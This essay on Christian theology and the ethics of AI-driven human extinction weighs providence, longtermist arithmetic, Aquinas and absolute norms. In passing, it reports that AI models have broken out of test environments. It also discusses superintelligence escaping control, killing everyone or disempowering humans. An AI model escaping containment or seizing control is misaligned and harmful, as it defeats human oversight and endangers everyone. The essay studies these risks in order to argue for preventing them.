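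Revelation, the last book of the Bible, gives less support to either side. Riedener cites its vision of the nations gathering for battle shortly before earth and heaven vanish (20:8–11), and infers that human-caused extinction is a real possibility. Bauckham denies that any biblical vision of the end describes self-destruction. The passage supports him, because fire from heaven destroys the armies before they can destroy anyone else. The Bible therefore doesn't predict that humans will wipe themselves out, but it doesn't clearly promise that they won't.

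We have better evidence in what God has already permitted. Christians believe that he governed the world during the Black Death and the Holocaust. Riedener argues that if all known misery is compatible with providence, it must at least be possible that God would allow extinction too. Someone who believes that God guarantees humanity's survival can reply that extinction is different in kind, because it would end the history in which God is carrying out his plan. The reply is serious, but it depends on knowing what the plan requires, and Christians have often been wrong about that.

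### Trust in God and checking the brakes

Riedener's main argument does not depend on knowing God's plan. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that every road accident accords with God's will. This might give Christians a certain serenity, since whatever happens has its place in a larger order, and confidence that God will reward their diligence. But it does not tell them how to drive, because God's reasons are beyond human understanding. Nobody can use those reasons as a guide to action or an excuse for neglecting ordinary duties. Christians should still stop at red lights, keep to the speed limit and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. Aquinas himself held that causing a death unintentionally is still wrong if one failed to take due care.

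If providence does not excuse a driver who endangers one pedestrian, it is hard to see how it could excuse a company that endangers everyone. It could do so only if God had specially guaranteed the survival of the species, and the case for that guarantee rests on the earlier arguments from Noah, redemption and the Last Judgment. Riedener finds none of these strong enough to rely on, and concludes that each generation must make sure it does not bring about humanity's end.

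The comparison with driving doesn't show that extinction is possible. If God had told a driver that his brakes would never fail whatever he did, he would have no reason to check them. But biblical promises rarely work like that. In Acts 27, Paul tells the passengers on a ship in a storm that God has promised to save all their lives. When the sailors try to escape in the ship's boat, he warns the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay on board. Paul evidently thought that God would keep the promise through what people did. When the devil quoted a psalm about angels catching him, Jesus refused to jump from the top of the Temple and answered that one must not put God to the test (Matthew 4:5–7).

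Pope Leo's remark that he sleeps at night but takes the experts seriously fits this pattern, since a person can be calm about the final outcome and still be alarmed by a particular laboratory.

Dominic Roser is a philosopher sympathetic to effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good. In a chapter of *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), which he edited with Riedener and Markus Huppenbauer, he argues that trust in God should affect how people act as well as how they feel. Effective altruists want to use every chance to shape the world, he writes, while Christian faith also asks people to let go of control. In the Bible, God had Gideon go to war with only 300 of his 32,000 men. The Israelites at the Red Sea were to stand still while God fought for them. In one of Jesus's parables, a farmer's seed grows while he sleeps, though he does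 not know how.

Roser offers several tentative reasons for this. God sees more of the world than humans do, and people who try to control everything may wear themselves out or grow proud. Some matters may also belong to God alone, and Roser suggests that humanity's lifespan might be one of them. But he notes that the Bible also plainly approves of planning. He adds that for most people the realistic alternative to deliberate action is thoughtlessness, which shows no more trust in God.

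In a footnote, Riedener asks whether this would allow Christians to check their brakes half as often as atheists. He calls such a position unstable. He thinks God's existence would either require full caution or justify giving it up, and he sees no reason why it would justify trusting events only up to a point. Even if it did, he adds, such limited trust would not remove the duty to reduce the risk.

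Riedener's all-or-nothing choice is too stark, because people regularly do what they can and then stop worrying about the rest. But Roser's examples do not justify neglecting AI safety. Gideon sent his men home because God told him to, and AI companies have had no such instruction. If humanity's lifespan is for God to decide, that counts primarily against the people who are putting humanity at risk.

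### The objection from the creed

The hardest objection came up in a November 2022 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. *A Theologian’s Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, an article by a Catholic priest, Wyg, had argued that theology must now reckon with humanity's power to annihilate itself. A commenter who was raised Catholic but had left the faith replied that Christianity cannot do this and remain Christian. The commenter argued that Christ's return is as central as his resurrection, and that the creeds, Paul and Jesus all imply that there will be living people and a church when he comes. On this view, the idea that humans might disappear first is secular, and no Christian doctrine of providence can accommodate it.

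The priest answered that Christians have long lived with the same tension on a smaller scale. God hopes for each person's salvation, yet individuals can fail, and deeply faithful people still look both ways before they cross the street. Theologians have many proposals for reconciling human freedom with providence, and Wyg saw no reason these could not extend to a whole species' freedom to fail. He agreed that the implications for theology are massive but did not think they were fatal.

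The critic rejected the comparison, arguing that theologians have to explain how some individuals can be lost because Scripture reveals that they will be. Scripture also reveals that Christ will judge the living, so allowing for extinction before then would mean explaining how something God has declared might turn out false. Another participant suggested that prophecy includes human effort, as when someone is certain of finishing a comment because he intends to finish it. The critic replied that this leaves God too little to do, since Christians believe that he acts in the world and doesn't merely foresee human actions.

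The critic is right that this problem is more about scripture than about free will. Christians have at least two possible answers. Some theologians, whom Wyg follows, hold that the date of the end depends partly on human conduct, so Christ might return during a catastrophe that humans had caused. Wyg is wary of this because it turns the Second Coming into a safety net for human failure. Alternatively, "the living and the dead" may mean only that nobody escapes judgment, in which case a God who raises the dead could judge an extinct species.

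Even a Christian who takes neither way out gets very little reassurance. The creed could guarantee at most that some people will be alive at the end. A disaster that killed 99.9 percent of humanity would leave about eight million people, more than enough to meet that guarantee. The creed also doesn't promise that the survivors will be free. *Christians and effective altruism* acknowledges that belief in a guaranteed future greatly weakens the case for longtermism, and turns to dangers such as gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose their influence to machines.

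A utilitarian would factor the probability of God's protection into the risk of extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk would be 10 percent without God's help, and that a believer is 95 percent sure he would prevent extinction. The remaining risk is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or half a percent, which is 40 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Many Christians would find it irreverent to discount a risk by the probability that God will intervene. The calculation is still useful to them because it shows how certain of God's protection they would have to be before the danger became negligible.

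### Kaufman's revision of providence

Gordon Kaufman, a theologian at Harvard, argued in *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985) that the bomb had put Christians in a situation their tradition had never faced. Some believers held that God would never allow a final catastrophe, while others welcomed one as the battle foretold in Revelation. Kaufman thought both attitudes weakened people's sense of responsibility. He traced the problem to the doctrine of God as a sovereign ruler who guarantees the outcome, and proposed instead to think of God as the physical, biological and cultural processes that together produced human life and sustain it. He also gave up the hope of an afterlife, because he feared it would make the danger seem less urgent.

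In *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On* (2025), Thomas James, a Presbyterian pastor who has written a book on Kaufman, questions whether God and humans compete for control in this way. He cites the theologian Kathryn Tanner, who holds that God's action gives humans their power to act. If she is right, God's providence does not reduce human responsibility. History offers some support, since Calvinists believed strongly in God's sovereignty and were famous for hard work and civic effort. The Hebrew prophets also described a coming disaster as both God's judgment and the result of the nation's own folly.

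James also doubts that panic helps. He thinks people face a possible calamity better if they trust in the final triumph of good than if they believe everything depends on them.

Kaufman was right that some believers use providence as an excuse, but their misuse of the doctrine does not show that it is false. He would have cared less about this distinction, because he judged religious ideas largely by how well they guide human life. His later theology has a difficulty by that standard. James reports that by 1993 Kaufman understood God mainly as creativity, which would go on producing non-human value and beauty after humans were gone. This is uncomfortably close to the view of those who would let machines take humanity's place.

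Process theologians, who follow the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, revise the doctrine less drastically. Their God draws the world towards his purposes by persuasion but does not override what creatures do. He could therefore want to prevent extinction and fail. Most churches reject this solution because it denies that God is all-powerful, and they can explain the possibility of extinction without giving up that belief, by saying that God permits what he could stop.

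### Why the idea came late

The critic in the forum discussion drew on Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who argues in *X-Risk* (2020) that people discovered human extinction only in recent centuries. An apocalypse gives history a meaning and a conclusion, whereas extinction would leave nobody for whom anything had a meaning. People found extinction much harder to imagine when the world seemed to have value built into it. In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres makes the stronger claim that the spread of Christianity made the idea of extinction almost unthinkable from late antiquity until the nineteenth century. Christians believed that people have immortal souls and that God's plan has a different ending. Many also believed that nature is a complete chain of beings from which no link could go missing.

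Aquinas fits this account, since he treats a universe without humans as an impossible supposition in a passage Wyg cites. The flood story fits less well. Bauckham notes that its first hearers knew the human race survived only because God wanted it to. That awareness faded when people came to worry more about their own nation's survival, and later when they felt they had nature under control. Christians could thus imagine God ending humanity, and even regretting that he had made it, but they found it hard to imagine an end that served no purpose of his.

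The history explains why older theologians wrote so little about existential risk, but it does not settle whether Christians can accept the idea now. Until around 1800, many naturalists, including Thomas Jefferson, doubted that any animal species could go extinct, partly because they thought nature was too well ordered. Fossils proved them wrong, and Christians came to accept that the mammoth was extinct without giving up belief in a creator.

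### The charge that AI doom is religion in disguise

Some sceptics suspect that the warnings about AI retell a Christian story. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known version of this comparison in a 2008 article on "apocalyptic AI". Early Jewish and Christian visionaries felt alienated in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a new one, where they would live in glorified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by roboticists and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, with evolution in place of God and minds uploaded into machines in place of resurrected bodies.

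Others have applied the comparison to fear of AI as well as hope for it. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* describes stages that religious and technological prophecies share. A time of trials leads to a crisis that threatens humanity's survival, and then to an intervention, which comes from a divine figure in religious prophecies and from something like a scientific breakthrough in technological ones.

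The AI story does resemble Christian accounts of the apocalypse, probably for historical reasons. People raised in a culture shaped by Christianity know these plots well, and that familiarity may make a forecast feel more convincing than the evidence warrants. The parts of the AI story that follow the old pattern most closely, such as the sudden break in history or the paradise that follows, therefore deserve closer scrutiny. The paradise fits the pattern better than the doom does, because a Christian apocalypse ends with justice and a renewed world, and a machine that killed everyone by accident would bring neither.

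Inferring that a belief is false because of its origin is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his theory because it reminded them of Genesis. That resemblance was not evidence for or against the theory, and astronomers later found the radiation that such a beginning would have left behind. A Christian has an additional reason to find the charge odd, since it only works if similarity to Christian teaching counts against a claim.

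Sceptics have a better argument from track records. Every past prediction that the world was about to end has failed, and AI researchers have often promised too much. In 1973 a British government review found the field's results deeply disappointing, and an expensive Japanese programme of the 1980s ended without its hoped-for breakthrough. Climate scientists, by contrast, have decades of forecasts that anyone can check against measured temperatures. This is a good reason not to treat Hubinger's 10 percent as a measurement, but it is no longer much of a reason to dismiss the danger, because AI systems now do much of what the early researchers promised, and models have already broken out of test environments. We cannot learn from the history of religion whether a more capable system would escape control, because that depends on how such systems behave.

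### Fatalism and date-setting

Christians who get this question wrong usually do so in one of two ways. Fatalists believe that God has settled the outcome, so human precautions make no difference. Some expect him to prevent the disaster and others would accept it as his will, but both conclude that they need do nothing. Fatalists are seldom consistent. A church council that trusts God to deal with superintelligence will still insure the building and lock the door, and it should explain why the larger danger deserves less care. Fatalism also has a secular form, as in the engineers whom Coxon accused of carrying on "because 'it's happening anyway'".

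Jesus said that nobody knows the day or the hour of the end, not even the Son (Mark 13:32). Date-setters nevertheless think they can tell from current events when it will come. William Miller, a Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. His followers later settled on 22 October 1844, and many despaired when the day passed. A Christian who announces that a new AI model is the beast of Revelation, or that a certain regulator is the Antichrist, claims to know more about the end than Jesus said anyone could.

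A forecast can mention a period of years without being date-setting. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, leaves a large chance that nothing of the kind happens, and ought to change if the evidence about the models changes. Date-setters take their evidence from a sacred text, and when the day passes they recalculate the date and keep the theory. They may also welcome each new disaster as confirmation, which makes them poor allies for anyone trying to prevent one. During the nuclear arms race, Desiring God warned Christians that those who tried to hasten Christ's coming by making war would be on the wrong side when he came.

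## Weighing how much human survival matters

If God might let humanity destroy itself, Christians need to decide how bad that would be. An AI that wiped out humanity would kill about eight billion people, and Christians would oppose that even if they had no opinion on the future of the species. But extinction might be even worse than the deaths of everyone alive. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1 percent would also prevent all future generations from existing.

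### The argument from large numbers

Utilitarians can put a figure on that future. Riedener sets out the calculation, although his own case does not depend on it. Suppose humanity survives for another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any one time, each enjoying a very good life of 100 years. The number of future lives is then

10⁹ years × 10¹⁰ people ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁷ lives,

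or 100 million billion. Now suppose a research programme makes this future more likely, and extinction less likely, by a millionth of a percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁷ = 10⁹ lives, so the programme does as much good as saving a billion people for certain. Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians "ought to focus all their efforts" on reducing existential risk.

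The same arithmetic greatly changes the result in the invented example of the AI company. A difference of five percentage points in the risk came to 400 million expected deaths among people now alive. With future people included, it comes to 5 million billion lives, and people now alive are a tiny share of the total. Saving all eight billion of them would then be worth no more than cutting the risk of extinction by eight millionths of a percentage point.

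The calculation depends on three moral premises. The first is that possible people count, so it is a loss if a happy person never comes to exist. The second is that distance in time does not matter, so a life in a million years counts as much as one today. The third is that value adds up without limit, so a tiny chance of an enormous total can outweigh a smaller, certain good.

It also depends on how well we can predict the far future and how long humanity is likely to last. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the objection that the effects of our actions on the far future are almost impossible to predict. This objection is weaker for extinction than for most things, because extinction is permanent, while the effects of a new school can't be traced after a million years. However, humanity will last a billion years only if every later generation survives its own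 dangers. If each century carried a 1 percent risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last about 100 more centuries, which makes 10¹² lives. The research programme would then save 10,000 lives in expectation instead of a billion, which is still well worth doing but no longer outweighs every other cause. Christians have a further reason to doubt the billion-year figure, because they believe that history will end on a date nobody knows.

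### What Christians make of the premises

Most Christians would hesitate to accept the claim about possible people. A couple who decide against a fourth child have not wronged that child, and Christians have long honoured monks and nuns who have no children. Riedener suspects that Christian love is "more about making people happy than about making happy people". But Christians also value new lives. In Genesis, God tells the first humans to be fruitful and promises Abraham as many descendants as there are stars. A Christian can be grateful for every birth without believing in a duty to bring about as many as possible.

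Riedener criticizes the premise about time in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a 2025 chapter. He does not think that delay matters in itself. If the universe froze tonight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, people would have just as much reason to buy a present for a birthday "tomorrow". He also shows that a simple discount, reducing a good's importance by only 0.01 percent with each year of delay, would make our interests more than 10⁴³ times as important as those of people in a million years.

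His own reasons for caring less about distant people are about how such care would affect our lives. People in a million years may enjoy things we cannot imagine, such as magnets moving around them in patterns, the way sounds do in music. He argues that we cannot genuinely appreciate goods like these, so a life spent promoting them would be inauthentic. It would also gain little meaning from our influence on these people, because that influence would be so indirect. He concludes that we should do much more for the far future than we do now, but that the number of future people does not make the living irrelevant. He thinks the United States should spend more on AI safety and should also help Ukraine for the Ukrainians' sake.

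This is a good reason not to devote one's whole life to the far future, but a weaker reason to think that harm to distant people matters less. Someone who buries poison that will kill a village in 10,000 years wrongs the villagers, even if their culture would seem strange to us.

Christians do count lives in some cases. A lifeboat crew that can reach only one of two sinking ships should normally go to the one with more people on board. It does not follow that enough possible people can outweigh the claims of actual ones. The crew is choosing between people who all need rescuing now, whereas on a utilitarian calculation it could leave both ships to sink if that slightly improved the odds of a very long human future.

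### Three arguments from Aquinas

Riedener thinks Christians should agree with effective altruists about how important it is to prevent human extinction, but for different reasons. He takes three of these from Aquinas, concerning humanity's purpose, pride and value. He considers only cases in which humans cause their own extinction before another intelligence replaces them. Strictly speaking, this excludes an AI that kills everyone and then carries on. The arguments from purpose and pride still apply to that case, but the argument from value is less certain because it depends on whether the AI has an intellect.

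The argument from purpose rests on natural law. Aquinas thought that people can learn God's plan from their natural inclinations to stay alive, raise children and seek the truth about God. Extinction would permanently defeat all these purposes at once, since people have to exist to flourish. Riedener therefore calls self-inflicted extinction a total moral failure of the species.

Celibacy is an obvious test of the argument from purpose, since Aquinas was himself a friar. He answered that the duty to have children falls on the community as a whole, just as an army needs some soldiers to fight and others to guard the camp. This answer works as long as only some people are celibate. In *On the Good of Marriage*, written around 401, Augustine considered what would happen if everyone gave up sex for the love of God. He said he would welcome it, because the City of God would fill up sooner and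 the end of the world would come faster. The argument from purpose therefore cannot show that Christians must always want a longer history. But Augustine was imagining people who freely gave themselves to God, and an AI disaster would leave nobody a choice.

Contraception is less of a problem for Riedener's argument. Aquinas condemned sexual acts done so that conception cannot follow, and many Christians today disagree with him. Riedener points out that they can still object to the "heirless self-eradication of our species", since a couple who use contraception do not stop humanity from continuing. His description of extinction as a failure by the whole species is more questionable. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a computer has not failed in her purpose if a laboratory in California causes her death. It would be more accurate to say that a few people had prevented everyone else from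 fulfilling their purpose.

The argument from pride concerns how humanity would die out. Aquinas regarded pride as the gravest sin because proud people reject the limits God has set for them, rather than merely giving in to weakness. One such limit is that decisions about life and death belong to God. According to Riedener, if humanity died out through its own technology, it would have overstepped in two ways, by overestimating its control over what it had made and by deciding the fate of perhaps millions of billions of people.

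Contraception is a harder test for this argument, because Riedener assumes that actively preventing someone from coming into existence is also a life-and-death decision. If that were true, every couple who limited the size of their family would be usurping God's authority. He suggests several replies, including that the command to love one's partner and children may authorise the decision. A simpler solution is to base the charge of pride only on the eight billion people already alive, since a life-and-death decision about them is already one that does not belong to a company.

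Accusing people of pride may also seem odd if they never intended extinction. Riedener replies that good intentions do not excuse a driver who speeds over a crossing to reach a meeting on time, since the driver has not taken due care. This shows that the driver did wrong, but not that the wrong was pride, since people also take reckless risks out of greed, laziness or fear. The commercial pressure and worry about rivals that Marks described are closer to greed and fear than to pride. An engineer who admits that nobody has a plan for controlling superintelligence is not overestimating human mastery either. The charge of negligence is easier to defend because it does not depend on the engineer's motive.

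The argument from value rests on the human capacity to know God, which for Aquinas makes humans the most valuable creatures in the material world. On Riedener's reading of Aquinas, a universe without humans would lack a whole kind of goodness that God meant it to have. A utilitarian, by contrast, sees only a difference of degree between a planet of flourishing societies and a planet with one lizard enjoying the sun.

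Aquinas concluded from this that animals exist for human use, and that a man who kills another's ox for his own ends wrongs at most the owner. Riedener keeps the premise but rejects this conclusion, because humans can be uniquely valuable and still have to treat other creatures as a loving guardian would. Their power over other species may even give them special responsibilities.

Riedener does not discuss one limit of the argument from value. If humanity is valuable as a kind of creature, a village of 200 people would preserve that kind as surely as 10 billion people would. The argument therefore gives Christians a reason to prevent extinction, but not to maximise the number of people or the length of history. It also does not cover survivors who live under a machine's control, although the term *existential risk* includes that outcome.

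Christian belief in life after death raises a more basic doubt about how much human survival matters. If the dead live on with God, extinction does not destroy anyone completely. Riedener leaves this question for another occasion, but Christians have long answered it in the case of murder. A murderer cannot excuse the killing by saying that his victim is in heaven. Killing is wrong because it takes an earthly life that was not the killer's to take, and the same reason applies to killing eight billion people.

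Riedener adds that people can accept versions of all three arguments without believing in God. They would only have to believe, as many atheists do, that humans have a role and limits they did not choose, and that it would matter if humans were gone.

### Who has the strict duty

Moralists distinguish the duty not to harm people from the duty to help them. The duty to help leaves room for choice, because nobody can help everyone. A Christian may give to a famine appeal one year and a hospital the next, and Aquinas taught that people should love those closest to them more. The duty not to kill does not allow this kind of choice, so a surgeon may not kill one patient even after saving a hundred others.

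Riedener places the reduction of extinction risk under the duty not to harm, which he calls a perfect duty, meaning one that people must fulfil in every case. An act that will kill someone in a thousand years is therefore as wrong as one that will kill someone next month, and charity cannot make up for failing in this duty. A utilitarian, by contrast, puts AI safety and poverty relief on the same scale, so an AI company could in principle compensate for a small increase in risk with large enough donations to the poor. For Riedener, the benefits of the AI itself may still count, under the doctrine of double effect, when people judge how much danger is acceptable.

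This reasoning works well for an AI company, but it less clearly applies to a nurse in Manila who has no part in building AI. Riedener avoids this problem by treating humanity as a single agent, so that "we" create the risk and "we" have to stop. He acknowledges that this is controversial. Yet his conclusion that Christians have strong reasons to donate money towards reducing the risk, even if they have much less left for traditional charity, is about individuals and needs a further argument.

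His own comparison with driving shows the gap. Drivers who neglect their brakes violate the duty not to harm. A pedestrian who knows about the brakes ought to warn people or call the police, but that is a duty to help. Riedener thinks that if humanity let an asteroid destroy it, this might be less grave than if it destroyed itself, though still a large-scale moral failure. Nobody creates an asteroid, so this too must be a failure to help.

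The strict duty therefore falls on the people who build, finance or direct dangerous AI projects. Government officials do not create the danger, but they have accepted a special responsibility to protect the public. Investors and paying customers are in between, since their money helps fund the work. For everyone else, reducing the risk is a form of help, which they may weigh against the needs of the poor. It may still be a high priority, because AI safety gets little money compared with most good causes and the people it would protect include the nurse's own patients.

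### Love for future generations

People who accept duties to later generations often do little about them. Piotr Wygnanski, the priest who debated extinction and the creed on the Effective Altruism Forum as Wyg, tries to explain why. Wygnanski (2024), in *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger’s Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity’s Future*, an article in the Catholic journal *New Blackfriars*, argues that secular longtermism is good at identifying the problem but weak at moving people to make sacrifices. He goes through four kinds of motive:

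- Self-interest fails because future people can do almost nothing for us.
- Concern for others usually depends on sympathy, which is difficult to feel for people who are far away in time and may never exist.
- Group loyalty grows weaker as the group gets larger, so family and nation tend to win against all future humanity.
- Moral principle runs into puzzles, such as how people who do not exist can have rights, and these make it easier to avoid paying the price.

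Wygnanski finds an alternative in Joseph Ratzinger, the German theologian who became Pope Benedict XVI in 2005. Ratzinger distinguished hope for the future from hope for eternity. A perfect society on earth always lies ahead, so the people who work for it never experience it. He compared them to Tantalus, who in Greek myth reached for fruit that always moved away, and warned that the present is "being used up" for the sake of generations still unknown. Eternity, as Ratzinger understood it, does not lie ahead in the same way, because Christians believe they can share in God's life now and that whatever they do out of love already belongs to God's kingdom.

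The idea of the Body of Christ, the community of everyone united with Jesus, connects this back to future people. According to Ratzinger, a person's relationship with God is bound up with everyone else's, even after death, since nobody can be fully at peace while others still suffer because of him or her. Wygnanski infers that the community includes people not yet born. Christians can then care for them as relatives they have not met, without estimating how many there will be.

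*Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, the article that started the forum debate, adds some reasons to want a long history. More time would let more people hear the gospel, and later generations may produce saints, music and forms of prayer that nobody today can imagine. Augustine's cheerfulness about a sooner end is also only one strand of the tradition, since the early Christian writer Tertullian reported that his fellow believers prayed for the end of the world to be delayed.

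Wygnanski says he is offering a motive, not a new proof of the duty. Whether the motive works depends on how people behave, and he presents no evidence that Christians who hold these beliefs do more about nuclear weapons or AI than their neighbours. His solution also helps only those who share the faith. He mentions some secular ideas that might also motivate people, including the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's point that much of what people do now, such as research on a disease, would lose its meaning if humanity had no future. If Hubinger is right about the next ten years, parents don't need a theory of future generations to worry about AI, because their own children are at risk.

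### William Paley's Christian utilitarianism

Some Christians have accepted the utilitarian method itself. William Paley's *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785) became part of the curriculum at Cambridge, and *Paley's Moral Philosophy* (Le Mahieu, 2002) credits it with a seminal role in spreading utilitarianism in England. Paley defines virtue as doing good to mankind, in obedience to God's will, for the sake of "everlasting happiness". He argues that God must want his creatures to be happy, because a malicious creator could have made everything taste bitter and an indifferent one would have had no reason to provide so many pleasures. He adds that teeth are made for eating, even though they sometimes ache. Paley therefore holds that "whatever is expedient is right", and that where scripture is silent, people can discover God's will by asking which acts increase general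 happiness.

Paley considered the objection that an assassin would seem to do good by killing a rich tyrant who makes a whole neighbourhood miserable and whose heir is kind and generous. He replied that an act has general as well as particular consequences. If this assassin may kill a man he thinks the world would be better without, so may everyone else who thinks the same of someone, and nobody is safe. Paley argued that secrecy would not justify the killing either, because a rule that permitted secret killings would be worse still, and God will reveal all secrets at the Last Judgment.

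Paley's test is useful for AI because a company might say that it may build a dangerous system since it is more careful than its rivals. If that excuse is valid, it is valid for every company that believes the same about itself, as most do. The general result is a race in which everyone builds. A Christian who finds Aquinas's account of natural purposes unconvincing can thus use Paley's test to reach a strict rule.

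However, the rule depends on a forecast about happiness. If Paley became convinced that allowing such projects would produce more happiness in general, he would have no grounds to object. He also held that pleasures differ only in how long and how intense they are, and refused to rank the soul above the body, so he has no reason to prefer humans to machines that enjoy themselves more. His mention of everlasting happiness makes the calculation harder, because a happiness that never ends is worth more than any number of earthly lives.

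### Hell and infinite value

Eric Sampson, a philosopher at Purdue University, uses this point against secular longtermists. In *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, he asks them to consider what he calls religious catastrophe, in which trillions of people go to hell forever because they rejected the true God or religion. Hell would be infinitely bad, or would keep getting worse without end, whereas extinction would be finitely bad, since even a very long human future would end when the universe could no longer support life.

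Sampson argues that the probability of hell is also not negligible. About 57 percent of people are Christians or Muslims. Nearly 19 percent of professional philosophers accept or lean towards belief in God, and assuming that a third of these believe in hell, he estimates that about 6 percent of a very sceptical profession do. Longtermists take nuclear war seriously even though its estimated chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century is 1 in 1,000. Sampson concludes that they must either work to save people from hell, for instance by paying missionaries, or stop working on dangers whose reduction has a similar or lower expected value, which would be most or all of them.

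Readers of Sampson's summary objected that the number of people who believe something is poor evidence about the afterlife, and they are right that his 6 percent is a survey result, not a probability. But a secular longtermist who rejects that figure still needs a probability, and any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value. An act with a 90 percent chance of an infinite reward therefore has the same expected value as an act with a one-in-a-billion chance. Earthly results make no difference, because infinity plus 10¹⁷ lives is still infinity. If almost any act might, by some chain of events, help someone to heaven, then a rescue and a massacre have the same expected value under this method.

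The possibility of making things worse causes a further problem. Suppose a missionary has a 60 percent chance of leading a man to heaven and a 40 percent chance of leading him to hell, because the man's old religion may have been the true one. The expected value is (0.6 × ∞) − (0.4 × ∞), which is undefined. Blackshaw (2024), in *Applying Pascal's Wager to Procreation*, extends this kind of reasoning to having children, who might suffer eternal torment. Someone who counted only that danger would have to regard human extinction as good, because it would prevent that suffering. If they also counted the children's chance of heaven, the expected value would again be undefined.

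Sampson's remedy is to choose the more probable option when the payoffs are equal. Nobody is indifferent between a 1-in-3 chance of infinite bliss and a 1-in-10,000 chance. This is sensible, but it replaces expected value with a different rule, which has alarming results. If the chance of heaven always comes first, raising one person's chance by one in a trillion would take priority over saving all of humanity from death.

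Longtermists can avoid infinities in two other ways, but both weaken their argument. They can set an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, but additional lives then count for less and less as the total approaches the limit, so the 10¹⁷ future people add much less to the calculation. Or they can ignore very small probabilities, but then they have to ignore the research programme that reduces the risk by 10⁻⁸. Neither remedy weakens the case for acting on a 10 percent chance that everyone now alive will be killed within ten years, so the case for taking AI risk seriously is much more secure than the case for letting the far future dominate every decision.

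Christians also believe that salvation matters more than survival. Jesus asked what good it would do people to gain the whole world and lose their souls (Mark 8:36). But most Christians leave the judgment of souls to God and ask what he has told them to do, so they do not try to maximise an infinite sum. In Matthew 25, which Sampson quotes on eternal punishment, Jesus condemns people for failing to feed the hungry. In that passage, people's eternal fate depends partly on whether they care for the bodies of others, so a Christian cannot use hell as a reason to neglect threats to life.

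### Giving survival too much or too little weight

People give survival too much weight when they let the enormous number of future people settle every question. One check is to divide that number by a thousand, then by a thousand again. If the conclusion stays the same, it probably depends very little on the evidence about the particular danger. Another sign is that they treat living people only as a means to the future, so that a famine matters mainly for its effect on the next million years. Ratzinger's warning about using up the present applies here.

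Some Christians make the opposite mistake and treat human survival as unimportant because heaven awaits. If this argument would also excuse a drunk driver who killed a churchgoer, it is flawed. Survival is a great good that people hold in trust, but it is not the highest good.

In many practical decisions the difference between Christian and utilitarian reasons does not matter, but in some it does. The utilitarian column below assumes someone who accepts the large-number argument.

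| Decision | Christian reasons | Utilitarian reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to fund research on controlling AI | Due care, and love for those at risk | A large expected gain in welfare | Agree |
| Whether an AI company may offset extra risk with gifts to the poor | No, because charity does not cancel a wrong | Yes, if the gifts do enough good | Part |
| Whether someone with no role in AI should give to AI safety or famine relief | Either may be right, and closeness can count | AI safety, if it reduces the risk at all | Often part |
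| Whether to aim for the largest possible future population | No such duty | Yes, if the additional lives are happy | Part |
| Whether to lie or kill to reduce the risk | No, for those who accept absolute norms | Yes, if the total result is better | Part |

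## Deciding what may not be done even to survive

Suppose a hostile government is about to switch on a superintelligence that would probably kill everyone, and a second government could stop it only by destroying the city where the engineers live. A utilitarian who trusts the forecast would say that killing a million people would be terrible but justified. Most Christian moralists would say that the second government may not bomb the city. They agree that human extinction would be a catastrophe, but they do not think survival is the highest good, or that people may do whatever it takes to secure it.

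### Martyrdom and Romans 3:8

A martyr accepts death rather than deny God or do wrong. Roman officials often offered to spare Christians who would burn incense before a statue of the emperor, and many refused even to pretend. John Paul II (1993), in *Veritatis Splendor*, an encyclical on the foundations of morality, treats this history as evidence that good results cannot justify every act. If they could, saving a life would surely have justified burning incense, and the church would have been wrong to honour those who refused. He adds that this view is not only Christian, and quotes the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it the greatest of crimes to prefer survival to honour. Jewish law also names a few acts that people must refuse even at the cost of their lives.

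Martyrs give up their own lives, however, while a president who refuses to bomb the city may be giving up everyone else's. Some Cold War Christians overlooked this difference. A writer in Christianity Today (1958) asked whether the martyrs had been "inexpedient fools", and objected to people who thought serfdom a lesser evil than martyrdom. But one person cannot choose martyrdom for another. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the British philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that the people of Warsaw already lived under the Soviet domination the West feared. He asked whether anyone could really believe they wanted the West to end their suffering with a nuclear bomb.

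The martyrs show that people may have to die rather than do wrong, but it takes another argument to show that people may not do wrong to save others. Christians usually start with Romans 3:8, where Paul condemns those who say "let us do evil that good may come". John Paul II explains the verse with a distinction from Aquinas. The object of an act is what a person deliberately chooses to do, and it differs from the person's further aim and from the results. Someone who robs a shop to feed the poor has a good aim, but the object is still robbery. A good aim or good results can make such an act less serious but cannot make it right. John Paul II calls acts intrinsically evil, meaning wrong in all circumstances, when their object directly contradicts the good of a person made in God's image.

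He also argues that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act. On its own, this supports caution more than absolute norms, since surgeons also have to operate without foreseeing everything. His main reason for absolute norms is that breaking them violates the victim's humanity and, even before that, the wrongdoer's.

Absolute norms are prohibitions because duties to help can conflict, as when a doctor has two patients and one ventilator, but a person can always refrain from murder. The norms also have to be precise. John Paul II quotes a list of evils from the Second Vatican Council that includes genocide, torture and slavery, but also subhuman living conditions and "any kind of homicide". The last of these cannot cover every killing, because Catholics accept that soldiers may kill in a just war. The norm that matters most for AI prohibits the intentional killing of innocent people,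 meaning people who are taking no part in violence, whatever their character.

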